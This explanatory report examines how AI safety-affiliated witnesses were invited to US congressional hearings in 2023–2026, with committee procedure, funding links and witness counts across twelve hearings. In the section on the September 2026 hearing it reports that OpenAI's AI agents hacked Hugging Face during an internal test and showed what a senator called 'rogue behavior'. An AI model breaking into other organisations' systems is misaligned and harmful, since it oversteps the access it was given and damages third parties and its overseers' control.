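# AI safety witnesses at US congressional hearings, 2023–2026: how they were chosen, how often they testified and what followed

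## What a congressional hearing does and which witnesses count as safety-affiliated

At a congressional hearing, a committee of the US Senate or House of Representatives takes testimony from witnesses and questions them, usually in public. Committees hold hearings to gather information for bills, check on federal agencies, investigate wrongdoing and draw attention to an issue. Artificial intelligence became a regular subject in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Witnesses have included company executives, civil rights advocates, national-security specialists, and researchers and advocates whose main worry is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own actions.

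### From notice to printed record

The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, whose official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is a useful example. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. They appeared before the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. A subcommittee is a smaller panel that handles part of its parent committee's subject matter. Its chair, in this case the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, belongs to the party that controls the chamber, sets the schedule and agenda, and presides. The ranking member, in this case the Republican Josh Hawley, leads the minority party's side of the panel.

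Each of the two men had his own chief counsel. Committee staff do much of the work before a hearing. According to the checklist in *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), one of several Congressional Research Service guides with that title, staff write the chair a memo on the reasons for the hearing, its intended outcome, possible witnesses and political considerations. They later prepare briefing books, which may include suggested questions. Staff may therefore have written a question that a senator reads aloud, so the question may not reflect a witness's influence.

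A House chair must then announce the hearing's date, place and subject, normally a week ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). The chair and ranking member can agree on a shorter period for good cause, or the committee can vote for one. Senate staff also aim to give at least a week's notice. Notices are brief. The Committee on House Administration's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), for example, gives a title, a date and time, a room and some contact details.

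Nobody can testify without an invitation. Staff look for candidates, often interview them, and approach them informally before the chair sends a formal letter. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. This is seldom necessary because, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, most people see testimony as a valuable chance to publicise their views. Minority-party members can also bring in witnesses, under separate rules and informal arrangements.

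The witness prepares a written statement, which is usually much fuller than the speech. Senate witnesses generally have to file it at least a day ahead, and many committees want it 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service guide to witness testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists what House witnesses from outside government must also disclose. They must report federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, from the past 36 months if they relate to the hearing's subject, plus any position such as director or adviser at an organisation with an interest in that subject. They don't have to disclose grants from private American donors, so a reader has to find out some other way whether a foundation concerned with AI catastrophe funds a witness's institute.

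At the hearing, witnesses summarise their written testimony. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, gave each of five witnesses five minutes in June 2023. Blumenthal had his three witnesses swear an oath before they testified, which is a custom of the Judiciary Committee, though most Senate committees rarely ask for one at legislative hearings.

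Members then question the witnesses in turns. House rules entitle every committee member to five minutes with each witness. Senate rules set no limit, and Blumenthal allowed seven minutes a turn in the first round of his hearing. The hearing ran just under three hours, and thirteen senators attended at least part of it, including four from outside the subcommittee.

After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record, and the committee may print the answers. After the May 2023 hearing, four senators sent questions to Altman, three to Marcus and two to Montgomery. One of the four who wrote to Altman was Thom Tillis, who did not sit on the subcommittee and is not on the attendance list, so these questions can reveal interest that a video of the hearing would not. The House Science Committee printed answers from four of its five June witnesses but none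 from Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic ethics, perhaps because no member asked her anything or because she did not reply.

Outside groups can get material into a hearing's record without having a witness, and a count of witnesses would miss that material. Blumenthal added ten such documents to the record of his hearing. One of them, a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes up more than 1,200 of the record's nearly 1,500 pages. Another is a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk.

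Hearing transcripts are published in stages. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) is a rush version of the May 2023 hearing, posted on the website Tech Policy Press the same day with advice to check quotations against the video. A Senate committee must put a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days. The official print takes longer, and the Government Publishing Office did not print the May and June 2023 hearings until 2024. House committees usually publish their transcripts too, although the rules do not strictly require it (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2015). The delay is a problem for research on recent hearings because a same-day transcript cannot include answers that witnesses write later.

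### Types of hearing

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes four types. A legislative hearing gathers information for one or more bills, including bills not yet introduced. An oversight hearing reviews how the executive branch carries out policy. An investigative hearing deals with alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties, and is more likely to involve subpoenas, oaths and hostile questions. The Senate also holds confirmation hearings on the president's nominees. A single hearing can fall under more than one type.

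A hearing's title is a poor guide to its type. The May 2023 hearing had "oversight" in its name, but it was closer to a legislative hearing held before there was a bill, because no executive agency was under review and Blumenthal introduced it as the first of a series meant to write the rules for AI. The Lugar Center's *Category Descriptions*, written for an index of congressional oversight, divides hearings differently, with separate categories for investigations of private companies and for fact-finding hearings, where experts describe conditions and executive-branch officials are usually absent. The June 2023 House hearing, with its panel of researchers, investors and executives, would probably go under fact-finding. Because the number of AI "oversight" hearings depends on the classification used, anyone reporting that number needs to name the classification.

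A committee has no duty to act after any type of hearing. It does not have to draft a bill, base a bill on the testimony, or vote on a bill it has already discussed.

### Meetings that leave less behind

Committees also hear from experts at roundtables and seminars, which are less formal than hearings and may leave little for the public to read. They can also close a hearing. A House committee must take a recorded vote in open session to do so, on grounds such as national security. A Senate committee normally keeps a transcript or recording of a closed session but does not have to post it.

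The hearing rules do not cover forums or private briefings that no committee convenes. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, reports that Senate subcommittees held two AI hearings on 12 September 2023, one day before the first AI Insight Forum. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted the forum. A party leader hosting a forum does not have to give notice or post a transcript, as a committee does for a hearing. Caucuses, which are informal groups of members with a shared interest, can also arrange meetings without these obligations.

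Senators sometimes mention in passing during a hearing that they have had private contact with a witness. Towards the end of the May 2023 session, Blumenthal said he had talked to Altman privately, and Senator Cory Booker mentioned his own conversations with Altman. The printed record contains nothing more about what they discussed. A senator who later repeats a witness's idea may therefore have picked it up outside the hearing.

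### Four groups of witnesses

Committees list witnesses by name and position, so a researcher who wants to compare groups of witnesses has to define the groups. The unit for counting is the witness seat, which is one appearance by one witness at one hearing, so someone who testifies three times fills three seats.

An industry witness speaks for a company or trade association. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, is a plain case.

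A civil rights witness is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy, surveillance or consumer harm from AI already in use. The label depends on subject, so the witness need not work for a civil rights organisation. For example, Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor who specialises in privacy, testified in September 2023 beside executives from Microsoft and Nvidia.

A national-security witness speaks mainly about defence, intelligence, export controls or competition with China. Dewey Murdick was the closest fit on the June 2023 panel, judging by his post and career. He headed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was a former official at the Department of Homeland Security.

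A witness can count as safety-affiliated under a narrow or a broad definition. The narrow definition covers witnesses who do not represent an AI developer and whose work or stated reason for testifying centres on catastrophic risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on how people can keep control of AI systems, meets it. The broad definition adds developers' representatives whose testimony centres on catastrophic risk and staff of policy institutes with substantial funding for work on that risk. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, meets only the broad definition.

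The choice of definition can change a count substantially. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) lists three witnesses for a hearing on 25 July 2023: Russell, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had begun warning about loss of control over AI. Two of the three count as safety-affiliated under the narrow definition, and all three do under the broad one. Amodei also meets the definition of an industry witness, so anyone counting has to state whether he goes in one category or both.

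The funding clause in the broad definition leaves some cases open to dispute. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that developers should assess risks before they train very large models and test those models before deployment. But whether he counts as safety-affiliated under that clause depends on who pays for RAND's work, not on what he said.

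Using the word "safety" also isn't enough to put a witness in the group. Marcus used it repeatedly in May 2023 and had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. But most of his opening statement concerned persuasive falsehoods, bad medical advice and careless product launches. Those harms can be serious without amounting to mass death or a lasting loss of human control, so on a strict reading he falls outside the narrow definition.

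### Party control

Because the majority party in each chamber chairs the committees, control of the agenda moves with elections. A Congress lasts two years.

| Congress | Years | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118th | 2023–24 | Democratic | Republican |
| 119th | 2025–26 | Republican | Republican |
| 120th | from 3 January 2027 | Democratic | Democratic |

The last row follows from the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House.

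### Committee reports and policy frameworks

Someone tracing a witness's idea after a hearing may come across a committee report, which accompanies a bill that a committee has approved. In the House, a committee can send a bill to the full chamber only if a majority of its members are present, and the chair then files the report. Members who disagree or want to add something can attach their own views.

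The same phrase is also used more loosely, since committees also issue reports on their investigations, which need not accompany a bill. The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) requires a majority vote before the committee may order such a report printed, and the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees* includes investigations among the subjects of committee reports.

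A policy report or framework states what some members think Congress should do. They can publish one without a bill or a committee vote. It has no legal force and does not oblige even the members who signed it to vote for anything. A recommendation in a framework has the backing of some members or their staff. A bill with a committee report has at least won a committee vote, but it must still pass both chambers and go to the president before it can become law.

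## How committees choose witnesses

A committee's chair controls the invitations to a hearing, but the minority party has a limited right to add witnesses, and people can decline an invitation. Because chairs have so much freedom, these rules can't explain why researchers worried about catastrophic risk sat on some AI panels and not on others. More likely explanations are the chair's agenda, an event or reputation that draws attention to a particular witness, and committee staff's networks.

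### The chair's freedom and the minority's day

Senate committees generally try to hear a range of views, according to the Congressional Research Service guide to arranging witnesses, but they may invite only people who hold one view. They can invite as many witnesses as they like, and may include a celebrity to attract news coverage. They also set the order of speakers, and may schedule a witness to respond to an earlier one. Some committees set themselves stricter rules. The Senate Finance Committee, for instance, directs its staff to seek a balance of views early in a hearing and lets every member choose witnesses.

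In both chambers, a committee's minority members can call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Senate rule exempts the Appropriations Committee. The House rule dates from a 1970 law that reorganised Congress. Before then, chairs usually granted such requests by custom, but a joint committee set up in 1965 argued that the minority needed a minimum safeguard in case a chair refused.

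The minority's right to call witnesses is limited. The chair still picks the day and place, and decides whether the minority's witnesses appear individually or as a panel, according to the Congressional Research Service guide to the House rule. The majority can invite more of its own witnesses for another day, and the committee is the sole judge of whether testimony is relevant. If a minority witness declines to appear, the committee doesn't have to issue a subpoena.

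Minority members rarely invoke the rule formally, though House Democrats did in April 2017, when the Financial Services Committee had to hold a second day of hearings on a Republican finance bill. Usually the two parties' staff negotiate and the majority invites some of the witnesses the minority wants, so the rule is needed only if negotiation fails. Neither chamber's rule sets how many witnesses the minority gets, so the number depends on bargaining. A safety-affiliated witness at a Republican-run hearing may be there at the Democrats' request.

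The disclosure rules for House witnesses probably have little effect on who gets invited, because witnesses make their disclosures in written testimony, after the committee has chosen them. The House aims to publish these disclosures at least 24 hours before the witness speaks, according to the Congressional Research Service, so they are more useful to members preparing questions.

The chair of a Senate committee often can't issue a subpoena alone. Some committees require the ranking member's agreement, others require a majority vote, and a few let the chair act alone in limited circumstances. A chair who wants to question a reluctant executive may therefore need support from the other party, or from colleagues who don't want to question the executive.

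### Patterns in hearings from 1960 to 2018

The political scientists Ban, Park and You have done the most thorough research on who gets invited. Their article *How Are Politicians Informed?* draws on the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018, or about ten witnesses a hearing. They later published a book on the subject, *Hearings on the Hill*. The article's data end about four years before ChatGPT's release, so they can only provide a baseline for the AI hearings.

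To classify witnesses by affiliation, the researchers first compiled more than a million organisation names from lobbying disclosures, the employers of political donors, a directory of Washington representatives, and lists of federal agencies and foreign governments. They assigned each name to one of 18 types, such as corporation, labour union, or think tank and university, then matched the list to the witnesses, partly by computer and partly by hand. About 3% of witnesses had no recorded affiliation. Among the rest, 25% were federal officials, 9% came from corporations, 8% from think tanks and universities, and 8% from nonprofits.

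None of the 18 types is specific to safety-affiliated witnesses. Stuart Russell would go under think tank and university, Dario Amodei under corporation, and someone from a nonprofit that tests AI models probably under nonprofit. Ban and colleagues did not code witnesses' ideology because the available measure relies on political donations, which many witnesses and organisations have never made. They also note that organisations of the same type often disagree.

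One study examined whether testimony differs by witnesses' affiliation by counting words that suggest analysis rather than anecdote in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and religious representatives used the lowest. But the gap between officials and citizens was only about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words. Word counts are also a crude measure, so this is fairly weak evidence that researchers provide more analysis.

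The main tests concern legislative hearings in the House. When a hearing was about a bill, committees invited more witnesses from a wider mix of groups, and larger shares of the witnesses came from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. When there was no bill, larger shares came from the federal government, corporations, and think tanks and universities. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that a chair who hasn't yet taken a public position is free to learn about the subject, whereas a chair with a bill to pass needs to know who will support it and who will object.

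Divided government also affected who testified. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, federal officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points. The share from think tanks and universities, which averaged 9.3%, rose by 2 points. The drop in officials occurred mainly on subjects the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches. The majority seems to have replaced the opposing president's officials with outside experts.

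Finally, Ban and colleagues tested whether Congress's own expertise affects which witnesses committees choose. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science and technology. The Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee had relied on it heavily. Ban and colleagues compared these two with the other House committees before and after the closure, and found that the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% at the two committees. Finding the right scientist takes knowledge and time, and the same reform cut committee staff, so the committees may have been less able to find outside experts even though they needed them more. Because only two committees were in the affected group, other changes at those committees might account for some of the fall.

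Ban and colleagues conclude that partisan incentives affect how much committees turn to outsiders for information and which outsiders they choose. They argue that the chair and the majority look for analysis when they have no position to defend, can control what happens to the policy, and have enough staff from party leaders to find it. Which party was in charge mattered less. Democratic majorities in the House heard from more unions and fewer trade associations, but the researchers found no effect on the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities.

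These results would predict slightly more outside researchers at House AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, when a Republican House faced a Democratic president, than under unified Republican government in 2025 and 2026. But a difference of two percentage points is too small to see in panels of three to five people. The results also may not apply to the Senate, where several of the best-known AI hearings took place. Ban and colleagues separated oversight hearings from legislative ones by looking for words such as "oversight" in the description, so the Senate's May 2023 hearing, *Oversight of A.I.*, might not have counted as legislative.

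### The chair's existing agenda

Two Senate hearings in the same Congress had very different panels, although Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House both times.

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud-computing company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, wanted light regulation of AI. He later noted that all four executives had answered against binding rules like those in the European Union's AI Act.

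The four executives' agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general think, because they all worked for businesses that profit from rapid growth in AI and the panel had nobody from outside the industry to contradict them. They know their industry well, though, and may have been right. Cruz may not be solely responsible for the panel's makeup. Democrats on the committee had the usual right to ask for witnesses, and may have chosen one or more of the executives.

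The other hearing took place on 30 September 2026, before a Homeland Security subcommittee whose remit covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its chair was Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the May 2023 hearing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) names the five witnesses:

- Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do
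- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models
- Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president of the cybersecurity company Dragos

Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo meet the narrow definition of a safety-affiliated witness. Nobody on the panel represented an AI developer.

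This panel suited Hawley's purposes as well as the earlier one had suited Cruz's. The day before the hearing, Hawley had announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design, and Ohm's testimony was about liability. Hawley's position also put him at odds with much of his party. His Republican colleagues Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, as the White House had been doing. A panel that reflected general Republican views would probably have looked more like the one in May 2025.

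Hawley's hearing also shows that Ban and colleagues' measure of a chair's intentions can classify a hearing as exploratory when the chair has already made up his mind. The hearing was about the security risk from AI hacking, and the liability bill didn't yet exist, so their method would probably treat Hawley as still learning. But he already knew what he wanted to do and used the hearing to promote it.

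The comparison can't isolate the chair's influence, though. The Commerce Committee deals with business, so it would naturally hear from companies, and a Homeland Security subcommittee would naturally hear about attacks. The hearings were also nearly seventeen months apart, and in that time AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems.

### From a published review to a seat

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published a review of the incident in August. On 9 September Hawley wrote to Altman to announce an investigation, and Mother Jones reports that he cited this review. He argued that OpenAI had known its agents were showing "rogue behavior" and had recklessly continued testing. He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, including why the company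 had continued and what other incidents it had had. Painter testified on 30 September, three weeks after the letter.

Hawley or his staff had used METR's findings in an official letter well before the hearing, so they didn't need a personal introduction to know that METR had something relevant to say. The letter is better evidence than usual of how a witness came to a committee's attention. METR probably wouldn't have been in it without the hack.

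But co-writing the review didn't guarantee a place on the panel, since Redwood Research had no witness there. It doesn't seem to have been necessary either, because Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo testified without having led the review. They may have been chosen for their organisations' reputations, or the subcommittee's Democrats may have suggested one of them. The ranking member, Andy Kim, wanted more than voluntary commitments from the companies, so he too had reason to invite people who would warn about AI. It's unclear who requested each witness, and therefore how much of the panel Hawley chose.

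OpenAI had also helped to put METR in a position to testify by letting the reviewers examine the incident. In a letter to Altman, Greg Casar, a House Democrat, objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. He noted that the investigators themselves couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Hawley treated the same review as reliable enough to justify an investigation. If committees come to rely on outside reviewers as witnesses, a company that decides who may inspect its systems will have some influence over who can testify about them with first-hand knowledge.

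Hawley said that he had invited Altman to the hearing and that Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company received the invitation on Friday 25 September, five days before the hearing. With written testimony due a day ahead, Altman would have had until Tuesday to prepare a statement on an incident already under Senate investigation. The short notice is a reasonable excuse, although Hawley had told the company in a letter more than two weeks earlier that the subcommittee was interested.

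The hearing also took place one day before the deadline for OpenAI's written answers. If Hawley had mainly wanted to question the company about those answers, waiting a week or two would have made more sense. He may have wanted to hold the hearing while the incidents were in the news and his bill was new. A witness's absence can also help a senator, because he can then say that the company wouldn't face questions. None of this shows that Hawley expected Altman to refuse, but the late invitation made a refusal more likely.

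OpenAI could refuse without losing much access to Congress. Its spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the preceding weeks. Most nonprofit researchers can't count on that many meetings, so a public hearing is more useful to them, and they are probably more likely to accept an invitation at short notice. The makeup of a panel therefore depends partly on who is willing to come. Altman had accepted invitations in May 2023 and May 2025, when the chairs were friendlier or the company had less to explain.

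### Staff and funded fellows

Because staff do the searching, people who can recommend names to them may affect who testifies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, among other causes, was paying the salaries of a group of congressional fellows. According to Fortune's summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

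The fellows were placed in offices that mattered for AI policy. Schumer's three main Senate allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May 2023 hearing, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on temporary assignment in government. Critics quoted by Politico called it a conflict of interest and feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain the companies sooner.

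The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains the fellows and helps place them, denies that its donors steer the fellows' work. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off, although the funder had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for its 2022 class. He said that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want to influence particular policies. Fellows and offices choose each other after interviews, then decide together what the fellow works on.

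A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reports that nine fellows worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the newspaper that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism's ideas, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considered it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

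None of these three accounts identifies a witness whom a fellow chose or recommended, and nobody appears to have shown that this happened. The Washington Examiner asked Senator Jim Banks's office whether its fellow had helped shape his bill on chip exports, a question about legislation rather than witnesses, and got no reply.

Some connections make the idea plausible. The House Science Committee's witnesses in June 2023 included Matheny of RAND and Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the Georgetown centre and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Zwetsloot had worked at the centre, and Open Philanthropy was its main funder. By October 2023 the committee had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy.

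However, RAND and the Georgetown centre are prominent research institutes, and a staffer with no connection to Horizon could easily have thought to invite their leaders. Lazzaro also doesn't say when the committee's fellow arrived or whether that person worked on the hearing. It is also unclear whether the fellow in Blumenthal's office had anything to do with the July 2023 invitations to Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Amodei.

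Cause and effect could also run the other way, because offices choose their fellows. A senator who already worries about AI is more likely to take a fellow who specialises in it, and would probably have invited AI researchers to testify anyway. A simple comparison of offices with and without fellows would not separate the fellow's influence from the senator's existing interest. Better evidence would come from staff emails, early drafts of witness lists, or interviews in which staff say who suggested each name.

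The strongest reason to take the staff explanation seriously is Ban and colleagues' work on the Office of Technology Assessment, which suggests that committees with less technical help hear from fewer researchers. If so, a fellow who knows whom to call could change who testifies without any instructions from a funder. Horizon presents its programme as a remedy for the same lack of expertise in government. But fellows' contacts will tend to come from the places where they have worked and trained, so even fellows who try to be neutral may suggest some kinds of expert more readily than others.

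## How often each group testified

Nobody appears to have published a complete count of witnesses at congressional AI hearings, or any count that separates people worried about catastrophe from everyone else. The count below covers a sample of twelve hearings with 47 witness seats. Under the narrow definition, safety-affiliated witnesses filled 7 of those seats (15%), while industry witnesses filled 24 (51%). Other defensible definitions put the safety share between 13% and 28%, and a different choice of hearings could change it further.

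### Published counts

The published study with the widest coverage of AI hearings is about what lawmakers said. In *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), Chamber of Progress announced that it had used a topic-analysis model on 28 AI hearings from that year. Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and labour. Over the year, members moved from talk of a new federal AI agency towards rules for particular sectors and risks. Chamber of Progress is a tech industry coalition, so it had a stake in that last finding. The announcement has no breakdown of witnesses, but if there were at least 28 AI hearings in 2023 alone, any count of a dozen hearings over four years misses most of them.

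Two general datasets could help build a fuller count. *C-QUERI* (2025) collects questions and answers from hearings on all subjects and gives the number of hearings and the average number of witnesses for each committee and Congress. It has no separate figures for AI. *Congressional Witnesses*, from the unofficial Congressional Hearing Database, lists 3,569 witnesses with their job titles but doesn't sort them into groups. Someone would have to do that by hand, because a title like "senior fellow" doesn't show which risks a witness warned about.

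The most useful source for counting testimony by group is *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which covers only the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The paper mainly examines how industry ideas spread to senators, but its appendix names every witness and gives each one an affiliation and a category.

### The "Oversight of AI" series

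The series had three hearings in 2023, with three witnesses each, and three in 2024, with four each. The January 2024 hearing was about journalism, and three of its witnesses came from media businesses or their trade associations. The April hearing was about election deepfakes, and its witnesses were New Hampshire's secretary of state and three chief executives of companies that work on synthetic media. Witnesses at the September hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", included William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member.

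Leach's figures for the series don't agree with each other. In her methods she reports that 21 people testified, which matches the 21 names in her appendix. In her analysis she writes that industry representatives "made up ten of sixteen participants". She doesn't mention leaving anyone out, so the sixteen is probably a mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. (There is at least one other slip: she attributes a remark by Nvidia's William Dally to the first hearing, though he testified at the third.)

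The figure of ten is easier to reconstruct. Her appendix labels eight people only "Tech Industry". Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she labels "Academia, Tech Industry", would make ten. But the label for Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, also mentions the tech industry, and including her would make eleven.

Ten of 16 is 63%, but ten of 21 is 48%, and the eight people labelled simply as industry are only 38% of the 21. Leach writes in her abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Her table supports this only if former employees and academics with industry ties also count. Her scheme is also poorly suited to counting safety witnesses, because it puts Bengio, one of the clearest examples, partly in industry.

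Counting safety witnesses takes more than one measure. Let $s_h$ be the number of safety-affiliated witnesses at hearing $h$, $n_h$ the total number of witnesses there, and $H$ the number of hearings. Then:

$$\text{Share of seats} = \frac{\sum_h s_h}{\sum_h n_h}$$

$$\text{Share of hearings with a safety witness} = \frac{\text{number of hearings where } s_h \geq 1}{H}$$

$$\text{Average share per panel} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \frac{s_h}{n_h}$$

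The share of seats gives each witness equal weight, so large panels affect it more, while the average share per panel gives each hearing equal weight. The share of hearings measures how often members had at least one witness from the group to question.

Four witnesses in the series meet the narrow definition of safety-affiliated: Bengio and Stuart Russell in July 2023, and Toner and Saunders in September 2024. They filled 4 of 21 seats (19%) and appeared at 2 of 6 hearings (33%). Their average share per panel was (2/3 + 2/4) ÷ 6, or about 19%. Adding Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who meets only the broad definition, and then Marcus, who arguably meets neither, gives higher figures.

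| Witnesses counted as safety-affiliated | Share of seats | Hearings with at least one | Average share per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Russell, Toner, Saunders | 4 of 21 (19%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 19% |
| The same, plus Amodei | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 25% |
| The same, plus Amodei and Marcus | 6 of 21 (29%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 31% |

The second measure is the same whether or not Amodei is counted as safety-affiliated, because he shared a panel with Bengio and Russell, but counting Marcus changes it a lot because he would be the only safety-affiliated witness on his panel.

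The choice of hearings affects the share of safety-affiliated witnesses even more than these decisions about individuals. Josh Hawley's hearing in September 2026 had three safety-affiliated witnesses out of five, while the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing in May 2025 had none out of four. Someone could argue that safety advocates dominate AI hearings by citing only July 2023 and September 2026, when they held 5 of 8 seats, or argue the opposite by citing only May 2025 and a House hearing on 1 December 2026, when they held none of 8.

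### A sample of twelve hearings

To reduce this problem, the sample uses a rule that doesn't depend on who testified. A hearing qualifies if it took place between January 2023 and 3 December 2026, its title mentions AI, and a committee document, Leach's appendix or press coverage identifies the whole panel.

The information on the six Judiciary panels comes from Leach. The previous sections describe the panels for June 2023, May 2025 and September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* names the four organisations that testified to a House Homeland Security subcommittee in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists the witnesses for 1 December.

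The witness list for the 2 December hearing is slightly less certain. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) gives the hearing's title and date but no witnesses. White names four in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. That is a normal size for a panel, but a news article could omit someone.

Each seat belongs to only one group, so the groups add up to the total. Anyone who speaks for a company or trade association counts as industry, even if they also fit another group. Amodei is therefore under industry in this table. Industry includes companies that don't develop AI, such as the magazine publisher Condé Nast. "Other" is for people who don't clearly fit any of the four groups, such as the mathematician Terence Tao.

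| Date | Committee and subject | Majority | Safety (narrow) | Industry | Civil rights | National security | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary: rules for AI | Dem. | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| June 2023 | House Science: AI and the national interest | Rep. | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| July 2023 | Senate Judiciary: principles for regulation | Dem. | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
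| Sept 2023 | Senate Judiciary: legislating on AI | Dem. | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Jan 2024 | Senate Judiciary: journalism | Dem. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| April 2024 | Senate Judiciary: election deepfakes | Dem. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Sept 2024 | Senate Judiciary: insiders' perspectives | Dem. | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce: winning the AI race | Rep. | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
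| June 2026 | House Homeland Security: AI and cybersecurity | Rep. | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sept 2026 | Senate Homeland Security: rogue AI agents | Rep. | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 Dec 2026 | House Science: AI innovation at work | Rep. | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 Dec 2026 | House Oversight: AI-enabled cyber incidents | Rep. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | | 7 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 47 |

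On the narrow definition, safety-affiliated witnesses held 7 of 47 seats (15%) and appeared at 3 of 12 hearings (25%). Their average share per panel was also about 15%. They held at least half the seats at each of the three hearings where they appeared, and the other nine had none. This pattern looks more like chairs devoting particular hearings to safety than committees routinely reserving a seat for it.

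Industry witnesses were on every panel except "Insiders' Perspectives". Their 51% share is much higher than the 9% for corporations in the long-run data on hearings from 1960 to 2018, but the 9% leaves out trade associations and covers hearings on every subject. This sample is probably unusual in other ways too, because it includes no federal officials, the largest group in the long-run data.

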